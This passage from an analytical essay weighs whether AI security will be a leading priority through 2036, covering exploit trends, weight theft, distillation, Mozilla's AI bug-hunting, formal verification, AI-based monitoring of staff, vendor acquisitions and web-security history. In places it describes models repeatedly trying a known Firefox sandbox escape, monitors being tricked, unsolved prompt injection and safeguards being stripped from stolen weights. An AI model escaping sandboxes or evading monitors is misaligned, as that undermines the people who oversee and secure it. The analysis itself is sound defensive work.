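Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploit capability into a single scale and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some sceptics had called the two models equal, but Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models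 scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of money for searching, and that spending could have produced much of the rise even with an older model. Nobody tested this by giving an older model the same budget.

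The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code and found one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter, which still saves people a lot of checking.

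A jump in exploits alone matters a good deal for attacks. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals roughly where the flaw was, which exposes customers who have not installed the fix. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026. A hospital that installs updates once a month was usually safe at the 2022 speed but no longer is. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like these became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

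Observers disagree about how alarming this is. In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026). *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think established security practices can largely control the threat. Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was not far behind, without a catastrophe. But even if established practices are enough, many organisations have never applied them properly and would now have to do so quickly. That is a reason to give security a higher priority, though much of the work would be fairly ordinary.

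The case about attacks also depends on the case about theft, because holding a model back protects nobody if somebody can take it anyway. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that on the day Glasswing began, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. They could use the model, but this was much less serious than having the weights, because Anthropic could still cut them off. With a copy of the weights, they could have removed the safeguards and used the model unobserved for as long as they liked.

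### Open models and the value of a few months

Guarding a model's weights achieves little if a similar model will soon be free to download. RAND accepts that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it has no benefit. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and Amodei estimates that American companies rarely lead them by more than six to twelve months. On that estimate, a model as capable as Mythos Preview could be available to anyone by about April 2027.

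Strong protection will take longer than that. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed plan for reaching level 5, targets 2028 or 2029 and starts with the buildings, hardware and staff that need years of preparation. Level 5 would come too late to stop anyone from obtaining Mythos Preview's abilities, so it only makes sense as protection for later models, whose abilities may be considerably more dangerous.

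The usual reply is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them, which was the reasoning behind Glasswing. A state that can steal models whenever it likes has no lag, since it gets each new model as soon as the developer does. Good security would preserve the lead from one model to the next, even though each secret soon loses its value. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a six-month lead could mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now. This reply is fairly convincing for attacks on software, where defenders can repair flaws in advance. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that countermeasures to them take longer to develop and distribute.

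### Copying without stealing

A competitor can also obtain much of a model's ability without access to its weights, through distillation. The competitor sends the model a huge number of questions through ordinary accounts, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk that RAND authors Lahav and Nevo gave in early 2025, mentions that OpenAI had just accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of the same thing.

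Distillation is a serious problem for the hope that locked data centres will keep AI abilities in one country. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI security will be a priority, because it gives developers something else to guard. They can limit each account's queries and look for suspicious patterns, although a competitor can open more accounts. Distillation is also slower and more expensive than theft, because the competitor has to train a model, whereas a thief with the weights only has to run one. Outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer has not released, so restricting Mythos Preview also made it harder to copy, at the cost of lost sales.

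Know-how is even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's scheme from weights to the methods that improve models, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Some of these improvements can be conveyed in a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so the size limits that protect terabytes of weights are useless for them. The same must be true of many scientific results that models produce. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A rival who learned of such a discovery could use it without having the model that made it.

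### What secrecy costs

Ladish guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He stressed that the figure was rough, but even a tenth would be a large sum for companies that compete mainly on how much computing they can buy. Lost productivity may be a greater burden than the expense. RAND writes that level 4 already requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers who can't examine a model freely will improve it more slowly, including those trying to make it safe.

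RAND proposes letting many people work with a model through software that prevents them from copying it, which would probably remove much of the cost. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also proposes limiting the strictest protection to the models that pose the most risk inside a company, such as versions without safeguards. That is cheaper than securing everything to the same standard, and a company could learn what works before extending the protection to other models.

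Competition is a harder problem. If one company accepts the costs, its rivals gain, so Brundage wants all of them to move together. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A common requirement would remove the advantage of neglecting security, at least within one country. It could also protect the largest companies from new competitors, since much of the cost of a secure data centre is the same regardless of how many customers its owner has. Public money could reduce that barrier, but it would also give the government more say in who builds the most capable models and who may examine them.

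## The case that AI will make computers easier to defend

AI could also make security less pressing over the decade, because software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. Owners can search their code before anyone else sees it, and their repairs last unless somebody reintroduces the flaw. AI might also make some strong but laborious defences practical, such as giving each employee only the access a task needs, or proving mathematically that a program never writes outside its own memory. On this view, AI-driven attacks are mainly a problem of the next few years, and computers in 2036 will be considerably safer than those of 2024.

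### Searching Firefox

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had long relied heavily on fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of odd inputs until one makes it misbehave. Fuzzing covers some parts of the code poorly, and finding the flaws it missed required scarce experts who could reason through the code. Early language models such as GPT-4 could also read the code, but they raised too many false alarms.

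Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the method that finally worked for finding bugs. The engineers point a model at one file, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask for a test case that triggers it. The model can run the test, so it can discard guesses that the test doesn't confirm. Many copies of the model work on different files at once. The team then removes duplicates, judges how serious each bug is, and writes and ships the fixes.

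In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence.

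Some of those layers stopped the models' attacks. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines the code of a web page, by tampering with certain shared objects in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla had frozen those objects by default instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later saw in their logs that the models had tried this method many times and failed.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. Attackers have the advantage when only people can find flaws, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on one flaw while a defender has to find every one. Holley says the AI model Mythos Preview could find every type of flaw that people can, and found none that an elite researcher could not have found.

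The number of flaws can be finite and still very large. One way to estimate it is to see how often separate searches find the same flaws. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and share 50, there are probably about 200 in total, but if they share only five, there are probably about 2,000. These estimates are likely to be too low, since both searches will find the easy flaws first. Rescorla notes that maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, already receive duplicate reports from researchers who use AI. The duplicates are a mildly encouraging sign that the number of flaws is limited, but they also mean that attackers with similar tools will probably find the same flaws as defenders.

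### When faster discovery helps

Whether faster discovery helps defenders depends on who used to find flaws first and on how long repairs take. Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a flaw and build an attack, and the defender needs D days to find it and R more days to write, test, release and install a repair. If both start on the same day, the attacker can exploit the flaw for D + R − A days, or not at all if that number is zero or less.

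The table uses invented figures. The defender finds the flaw before the attacker in the first four rows and after the attacker in the last two.

| Situation | Defender finds flaw | Repair in place | Attacker ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 100 | Day 160 | Day 200 | Safe by 40 days |
| Both search ten times faster | Day 10 | Day 70 | Day 20 | Exposed for 50 days |
| Repairs also ten times faster | Day 10 | Day 16 | Day 20 | Safe by 4 days |
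| Fast search, slow repairs, attacker starts 60 days late | Day 10 | Day 70 | Day 80 | Safe by 10 days |
| Before AI, attacker quicker | Day 200 | Day 260 | Day 100 | Exposed for 160 days |
| Both search ten times faster, attacker quicker | Day 20 | Day 80 | Day 10 | Exposed for 70 days |

Faster discovery therefore helps defenders who used to find flaws after attackers did, and can harm those who used to find them first. If both sides search k times faster and repairs take as long as before, the exposure is R − (A − D)/k days. As k grows, this approaches R, so exposure eventually depends almost entirely on repair time.

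Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which can make up for slow repairs. Mozilla had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, so Rescorla considers Firefox a poor guide to what others can expect. Most organisations will get such tools at about the same time as their attackers.

### Why repairs are slow

Repairs have so far lagged well behind discoveries. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629 of those flaws.

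On 22 May, the same count stood at 1,596 reports and 97 repairs, according to a message that Openwall (2026) archived. In just over five months, the share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that period's average pace of about three repairs a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic may not know of every repair and sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. But it also had confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported because it lacked the staff to do so.

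Money clearly helps defenders find and fix flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. In an update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Many open-source projects have far fewer resources, even though large companies depend on their code.

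A published repair has to reach the machines that need it. Changing one line may take a programmer ten minutes, but a hospital has to find a time to switch off its scanners and check that they still work afterwards. AI can run some of the tests, but the hospital still has to take the scanners out of use. For older equipment, the manufacturer may no longer exist, so nobody will write the repair. Rescorla points out that many critical systems are underfunded and understaffed, and recommends that governments fund them.

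Programmers also keep adding flaws, and AI helps them write code faster. If AI halves the flaws per thousand lines but triples the number of lines, programmers add 50 per cent more flaws. Even Holley warns, in a footnote, that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply faster than anyone could find them.

Developers can also replace old code instead of repairing it. Much of it is written in C and C++, where a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite a program's memory. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most such errors, but translating a large program used to cost too much. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, which Anthropic's Fable model helped move to Rust in less than two weeks. But he considers the security benefit of such rewrites an open question, because engineers can hardly review that much new code, so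 they end up trusting it.

In July 2026 Rescorla judged that the situation "favors attackers and may continue to do so for some time". In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also thought that attackers might gain first, though they expected defenders to gain in the long run. The dispute is over how long attackers will have the advantage. If they have it for two or three years, security would probably be a very high priority in the late 2020s and a lower one by 2036. If old systems and slow repairs extend that to ten years, it would cover the whole forecast period.

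### From tests to proofs

Formal verification could end the race to find and repair certain flaws by proving that a program does not contain them. Unlike an ordinary test, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a formal proof covers every possible input.

Suppose a program copies a name, letter by letter, into a slot with room for 16 letters. If it writes a seventeenth, that letter overwrites whatever is next in memory, which attackers can often exploit to run their own commands. A tester might try names of 5, 16 and 40 letters. A proof instead relies on the program's steps. The program starts at position 1, writes a letter only after checking that the position is no higher than 16, then moves forward by one. Every letter it writes therefore goes in positions 1 to 16, whatever the name is.

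Proofs about real programs have a huge number of steps, and people make mistakes in them. Verification engineers therefore write each proof in a formal language for a proof checker, such as Rocq or Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This work suits language models well despite their errors, because the checker rejects a wrong proof. The model can then try again, using some more computing time, whereas a mail assistant that makes a mistake may already have sent the email.

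Before AI could write them, such proofs took a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, at about three person-years. The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years to verify, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

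In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the results of a few weeks' work on open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds inputs into a library at a particular entry point and looks for a crash. Fuzzing covers only the inputs it tries, so Claude wrote proofs, which Rocq checked, that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, though there were others that Claude could not prove. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

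Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years is not quite fair, because the seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs establish only that a program does not crash or misuse memory. But OpenNET also reports a proof of the more demanding kind, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Even allowing for the difference, the new proofs take far less work.

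The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a RISC-V chip, and they do not cover faulty hardware or code that the program loads while running. Most servers and personal computers use other chips, mainly x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V. That removes the RISC-V limitation in principle, but so far only for one program.

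A program can also be insecure without ever crashing. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes one in the messaging software Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. A proof that the software never crashes would not have ruled this out. Somebody would have had to specify who may log in as an administrator and prove that the code enforces that rule. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck. "No crash" means much the same for every library, which probably explains why the project could cover so many, but rules about who may see or do what differ between systems.

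A proof also doesn't cover the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime it ran on. Anthropic and Leip avoid part of this problem by proving statements about the finished machine code, so they don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

Galois, which sells verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security may no longer depend on a race to patch. That claim is too strong for the next few years, but it could come true for some widely used components well before 2036. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* sensibly recommends lower-risk projects on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans to get the verified code adopted, since equipment such as a hospital scanner will otherwise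 keep running the old version.

### Cheaper guards

Even perfect software would not stop an employee from copying files he has permission to open. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, addressed this danger in a 2024 essay, *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. The essay is mainly about insiders at AI companies, but Shlegeris thinks most outside attackers also have to impersonate an insider first.

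Security engineers have long known that people should have access only to what their jobs require. Companies rarely apply this principle strictly because setting up the permissions is so tedious. According to Shlegeris, this is why SELinux, a tool for setting very detailed permissions on Linux computers, is hardly used outside the military. An administrator might have to write 100 lines of permissions for one small program, run the program, see what fails, and revise the permissions. An AI could do this quickly and spare the administrator the tedium.

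Shlegeris also suggests having an AI read every command that staff type, block the most suspicious ones and alert a colleague. For some tasks, staff could lose the dangerous permissions altogether and instead tell an AI in plain English what they need done. AI could also investigate far more alerts than people have time for. Something similar already happens at a bank in Glasswing, where Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, according to Anthropic.

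An AI that watches staff can be tricked. Shlegeris replied that a spy inside a company gets few attempts, because the company can catch and dismiss the spy after the first trick, even if the hundredth would have worked. This is an advantage over the mail assistant, which strangers can attack repeatedly at no risk, though Shlegeris admitted that spies can practise at home on public models. Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce the overall risk, and set aside the possibility that the AI itself might work against the company.

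Readers of the essay raised two further objections. The first was that good access control often requires people to change how they work, and staff at a company in a hurry will resist extra steps. AI could reduce this problem by making the secure way of working the easier one. The second, which seems harder to answer, was that an AI with the power to block commands, change permissions and investigate incidents is an excellent target, because whoever manipulates it can use those powers to hide an attack.

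### Secure software and insecure models

Formal verification does little to help the model itself resist manipulation. A proof needs an exact statement, such as "never write outside this slot", and nobody has an exact definition of "never follow an instruction that the owner would not want followed". Whether an instruction in an email is legitimate depends on who sent it, what the owner asked for and, often, unwritten expectations. A language model also has no equivalent of the line of code that checks the position before writing. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights that no programmer wrote, and nobody knows how to derive such a guarantee from them.

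Engineers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. For example, they could prove that a wrapper never sends an email to an address the owner has not approved, whatever the model requests. Such proofs would make restrictions on agents much more reliable, but would not let the agents do any more than before.

Even a complete proof that the mail program was correct would not have prevented the mailbox theft described earlier. Rescorla expects agents to take years to reach even an acceptable level of safety and security.

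AI may therefore secure ordinary software while AI systems stay hard to secure. The loose version of the prediction would then weaken over the decade as defences against AI-driven attacks improved, but the strict version could still come true. A bank might spend less on emergency patches and more on controlling its AI agents. Some agents would guard the bank's other computers, and the bank would have to protect those agents from manipulation too.

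## The case that AI security will be one priority among many

There are two arguments for expecting AI security to be one priority among many, and neither depends on the threats being small. First, if nearly all of a bank's software contains AI by 2036, the people who protect the software will also protect the AI, so the bank may spend heavily on controlling its AI agents but no longer call that work AI security. Second, boards and governments can put only a few problems first, and AI security has to compete with worries about jobs, energy and much else.

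### Absorption into ordinary security work

In the Stanford interview *AI & Cybersecurity*, Boneh asked whether AI would still be as "hot" in five, ten or twenty years. Altman replied that firms had stopped calling themselves an "internet company" or a "mobile company" within a few years because the labels applied to everyone. He hoped that in five or ten years "no one talks about being an AI company anymore", and thought AI might by then be less hyped but far more powerful.

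He was talking about AI as a whole, and a few minutes later he called AI security undervalued. Applying his remark to security requires assuming that a firm with no separate AI strategy will have little use for a separate AI security department.

That step is easier to accept if AI mostly brings familiar problems. *Why AI has made security hard*, from the practitioner newsletter Frankly Speaking, argues that AI "rarely invents a novel vulnerability out of thin air". Instead it magnifies a company's existing bad habits, such as careless permissions and weak code review. Where a programmer might set one permission too loosely, an agent can copy that setting into hundreds of services in seconds. The newsletter also finds AI much harder to secure at companies still experimenting with it than at those with established AI systems. If so, some of the difficulty should fade as companies gain experience,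 even without a technical breakthrough.

Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu's catalogue of AI security products also suggests continuity. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) explains that the catalogue sorts products by eight kinds of AI asset and six security functions. The functions come from a framework that the American standards agency NIST wrote for computer security in general.

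Prompt injection fits this picture less well. The research company Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit either weak access control or prompt injection. Security departments have decades of experience with access control. But David C's comparison with SQL injection showed that the established fix for trusting unchecked input doesn't work against prompt injection, even though the mistake looks the same. Gartner's forecast combines the two, so it doesn't show how much of the future work will be routine. Departments can still take on a problem they cannot solve, as they did with phishing.

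### Large vendors buy the specialists

Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of the startups in this market, which it thinks will grow by more than two-thirds in 2027. These purchases had begun by April 2025, when Palo Alto Networks (2025), one of the largest security companies, announced a deal to buy Protect AI. The startup's technology became a central part of Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*. A year later Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Koi, which secures coding agents on employees' machines. It also bought Portkey that year to help secure agents.

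In September 2025 F5, whose products manage and protect application traffic, announced that it would buy CalypsoAI. The price was $180 million, according to SMEStreet's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI to Bring Advanced AI Guardrails to Large Enterprises*. In December 2026 F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity, which secures AI agents (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). A month earlier, CrowdStrike (2026) had announced a deal to buy Fiddler, whose software records what agents did and why. It also agreed to buy Dreadnode, which attacks AI systems before release to find their weaknesses. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode.

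AI companies are also buying security companies. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for vulnerabilities, and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents. Kovacs (2026) reports that Anthropic bought Opaque, whose technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware keeps it protected. In these cases security becomes part of the AI product, and customers may never buy it separately.

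A small directory gives a rough idea of how many AI agent security tools are being acquired. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) lists 83 tools and records an acquisition for 23 of them. Nine of those records date from 2025 and 14 from 2026, with two months of the year left.

Some AI security products seem more likely than others to survive on their own. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care of KuppingerCole Analysts, who earlier defined the fraud-prevention market at Gartner, said he thinks stand-alone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time" because AI developers and gateway makers will include it in their own products. He expects the lasting category to be software that determines, while an agent is working, what the agent may do and on whose behalf.

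The directory's figures are consistent with Care's view so far, though the numbers are small. Six of its 16 prompt-injection filters and guardrails have an acquisition record, compared with two of its 12 tools for protecting agents as they run. But five weeks after the interview, F5 agreed to buy Zenity, whose software learns what each agent is supposed to do and enforces limits on it, much as Care described. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, said the reason was that Zenity understands agents but can enforce limits only as far as other companies' platforms allow, while F5 can block traffic but does not know what an agent is meant to be doing. Agent protection may well last as a category even if few independent companies remain in it.

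Care's comparison with fraud is perhaps the best model for this outcome. At first, none of the payments, risk or IT teams owned fraud prevention or its budget. It became a proper market when buyers wanted one system to combine the warning signs and decide on each transaction. Banks now treat it as a permanent expense, but few people would say it leads their technology agenda.

Absorption could still take a long time. Gartner says established security products tend not to distinguish AI applications from other programs, so their makers will have to change them considerably. In September 2026 HiddenLayer raised $100 million as an independent specialist (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). An older Frankly Speaking post, *How the AI security space will evolve*, predicted that most AI security companies would not last, because firms would use ready-made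 language models instead of building their own and would have little need for tools that monitor home-made ones. It named Noma as unlikely to gain lasting traction, but Noma was still adding to its product in October 2026. Even if the post was right about demand, it may have underestimated the startups' ability to change what they sold.

### Absorbed does not mean unimportant

The acquisitions suggest that AI security will become less visible, but they are weaker evidence that it will become less important. F5 would be unlikely to pay $700 million for Zenity if it expected customers to lose interest in AI security.

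Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a general security platform and $100,000 for a separate product that monitors its AI agents. The platform's vendor buys the maker of that product, adds it to the platform and raises the price to $1.1 million. The company has the same protection at the same total cost, but its separate spending on AI security has fallen to zero, so Gartner would record a decline in that category.

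If agents come to do most of the company's work, the platform might eventually do little except monitor them. AI security would then take the largest share of security spending, as the narrow reading predicts, even though the budget wouldn't list it separately. Alternatively, agent monitoring might remain a minor feature that few customers notice. Sales figures for separate AI security products would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to ask how security staff spend their time and which parts of the platform the company would refuse to give up.

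Absorption therefore counts most clearly against the broad reading, because a routine task seldom outranks everything else a company does with technology, even when it takes a large share of a department's budget.

### Competition for attention

Inside companies, the main priority competing with AI security is often the wish to use more AI. *Why AI has made security hard* describes a product team that considers an agent a triumph if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a CISO sees the other 10 per cent as a source of possible breaches. At companies that are still experimenting, leaders want the benefits immediately and treat security limits as a threat to speed. The CISO can be right about the risk and still lose the argument because the product team has results to show.

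Governments have more competing priorities to consider, including jobs, loss of control over AI systems, energy, the protection of children and competition with China. Several of these meet Downs's conditions for holding attention better than AI security does. People know when they have lost a job, and households see their electricity bills. Parents can campaign if a chatbot harms their child. But hardly anyone would notice the theft of a model unless the thief used it for something dramatic.

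The broad reading requires AI security to outrank every rival, which makes it harder to satisfy with each added rival. If AI security had a 70 per cent chance of outranking each of the five, and the comparisons were independent, its chance of outranking all five would be 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The comparisons aren't independent, because one devastating attack could put security above everything at once. That raises the figure, but it cannot exceed 70 per cent. The middle reading is much easier to satisfy, since AI security can rank below jobs and energy and still be among the top few.

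Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general reason to expect security to share the agenda. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make trials faster, and criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

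In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. If AI spreads as gradually as they expect, companies will hand over valuable accounts and decisions to agents slowly and will have time to make securing those agents routine.

Kapoor and colleagues want many defences against AI's risks and call societal resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience is the ability to keep functioning through a shock and recover from it. A resilient hospital keeps tested backups and can treat patients while its computers are down, whether the cause is an AI-driven attack, a faulty update or a flood. Only part of the spending on resilience would count as AI security, even under the loose version of the claim. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable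 models to remain widely available, so they put less weight than Brundage does on keeping models from people who would misuse them. They write that resilience "must become central", but this is a recommendation, and governments may not follow it.

Slow institutions could also make security more urgent. A criminal group can start using a new model the week it comes out, without a procurement process or a regulator's approval. A hospital may need months to install the security fixes that the same model makes necessary. Slow adaptation delays AI's benefits and the defences without delaying many of the attacks. That would keep security high on the agenda at least until defenders caught up.

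### When a rival concern becomes a security problem

Of the priorities that compete with AI security, loss of control is the most likely to become part of it, at least in part. Alongside the Fiddler and Dreadnode deals, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, announced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets people stop any AI agent. Otto reports that Kurtz said the switch sits outside the model, where an agent cannot argue with it or rewrite it. He argued that companies can put more agents to work when they are more certain they can stop them.

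Kurtz described this as a move from security to safety, and called safety "the bigger opportunity". Altman had instead predicted that safety problems would become security problems. The difference hardly matters for a budget, because the same vendor sells the product, probably to the same department. Under Rescorla's convention, an agent that goes wrong without an attacker is a safety problem, but the cost of stopping it may well be counted as security spending.

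Kurtz has a product to sell, and many people who fear loss of control want something no security vendor offers. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, mentions an open letter in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked workers at leading AI companies to consider leaving, and connects it with efforts to slow the release of increasingly unsafe models. A kill switch for a company's own agents does not meet the demand for slower releases, and might even speed up deployment if Kurtz's argument is correct.

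Competition with China also overlaps with security, since governments that want to stay ahead have a reason to prevent the theft of models. But the same rivalry encourages them to build quickly and avoid burdening their own companies. Jobs and energy overlap much less with security. An office worker replaced by an AI agent loses her job even if the agent is perfectly secure. Protecting children is also mostly separate, because a chatbot can harm a child even if nobody has hacked it.

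### Where the four cases part

The absorption argument relies most on earlier shifts in computing, namely the internet and mobile phones. Those who think weak defences will limit the use of AI can reply that engineers found a fix for SQL injection but have none for prompt injection. Even a good precedent might support both sides, if security became routine only after years near the top of the agenda.

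People also disagree about whether serious harm will occur, and when. Those who fear stolen models and AI-driven attacks expect severe damage unless somebody acts early. If AI eventually favours defenders, losses should rise for a few years and then fall. The view that AI security will be one priority among many fits best with steady, tolerable losses, like those from card fraud.

It is also unclear whether firms that worry about AI security will spend money on it. If security concerns prevent them from using agents more widely, they should be willing to give up other things to pay for it. Very low total spending would count against that argument, but low spending on separate security products would not, since firms could be buying security as part of larger contracts.

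Finally, the four cases depend to different degrees on whether governments keep security at the centre of their AI policy. Brundage's argument depends on this heavily, because he thinks companies will protect their models too little if left alone. Ordinary firms that want to protect their own agents have reasons to pay for security even if governments make it a lower priority.

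## How security became a priority on the web

The web is the best-documented precedent for the absorption argument. In 1998, few people who built websites thought much about attackers. By 2015, their tools handled much of the protection for them. This change followed a decade in which worms shut down government websites and thieves stole millions of card numbers.

### A cure nobody had to use

On 25 December 1998 the hacker magazine Phrack published the first public description of SQL injection, in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998). The researcher Jeff Forristal, writing under that pseudonym, showed that the attack worked against Microsoft's database software. A colleague had already warned Microsoft, but by Forristal's account, the company replied that this was not a problem.

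The article also described the fix, which was to pass visitors' input to the database separately, as parameters. Engineers therefore knew how to prevent SQL injection from the day the public learned of it, but hardly anyone had a reason to bother, because a vulnerable website worked normally until somebody attacked it. Forristal later recalled, in eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered*, that few websites at the time used full Microsoft SQL Server databases, so there was not much to attack.

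### The worms of 2001

Worms, which spread from computer to computer without anyone's help, were harder to ignore. In July 2001 one called Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's software for running websites. It used a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier, but many server owners had not installed it.

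In *Information Security*, Rhodes (2001), chief technologist of Congress's audit office, the GAO, told Congress about the damage from Code Red. On 19 July the worm infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours. The Defense Department briefly shut its public websites, and FedEx delivered packages late. A consultancy estimated that Code Red and its successor had infected 975,000 servers and cost more than $2.4 billion in repairs, checks and lost productivity. Such estimates are rough, but they show that Microsoft's customers bore nearly all of the cost, which is the same problem of incentives that Brundage sees in the theft of AI models.

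Official concern had achieved little before then. The GAO had listed information security as a government-wide high risk since 1997, but Rhodes reported that virtually all of the largest agencies still had significant weaknesses.

Customers had more influence because they could switch to a competitor's product. In September 2001 a second worm, Nimda, hit the same Microsoft software. The Register (2001) reported that Gartner had advised companies hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives", such as the free Apache web server.

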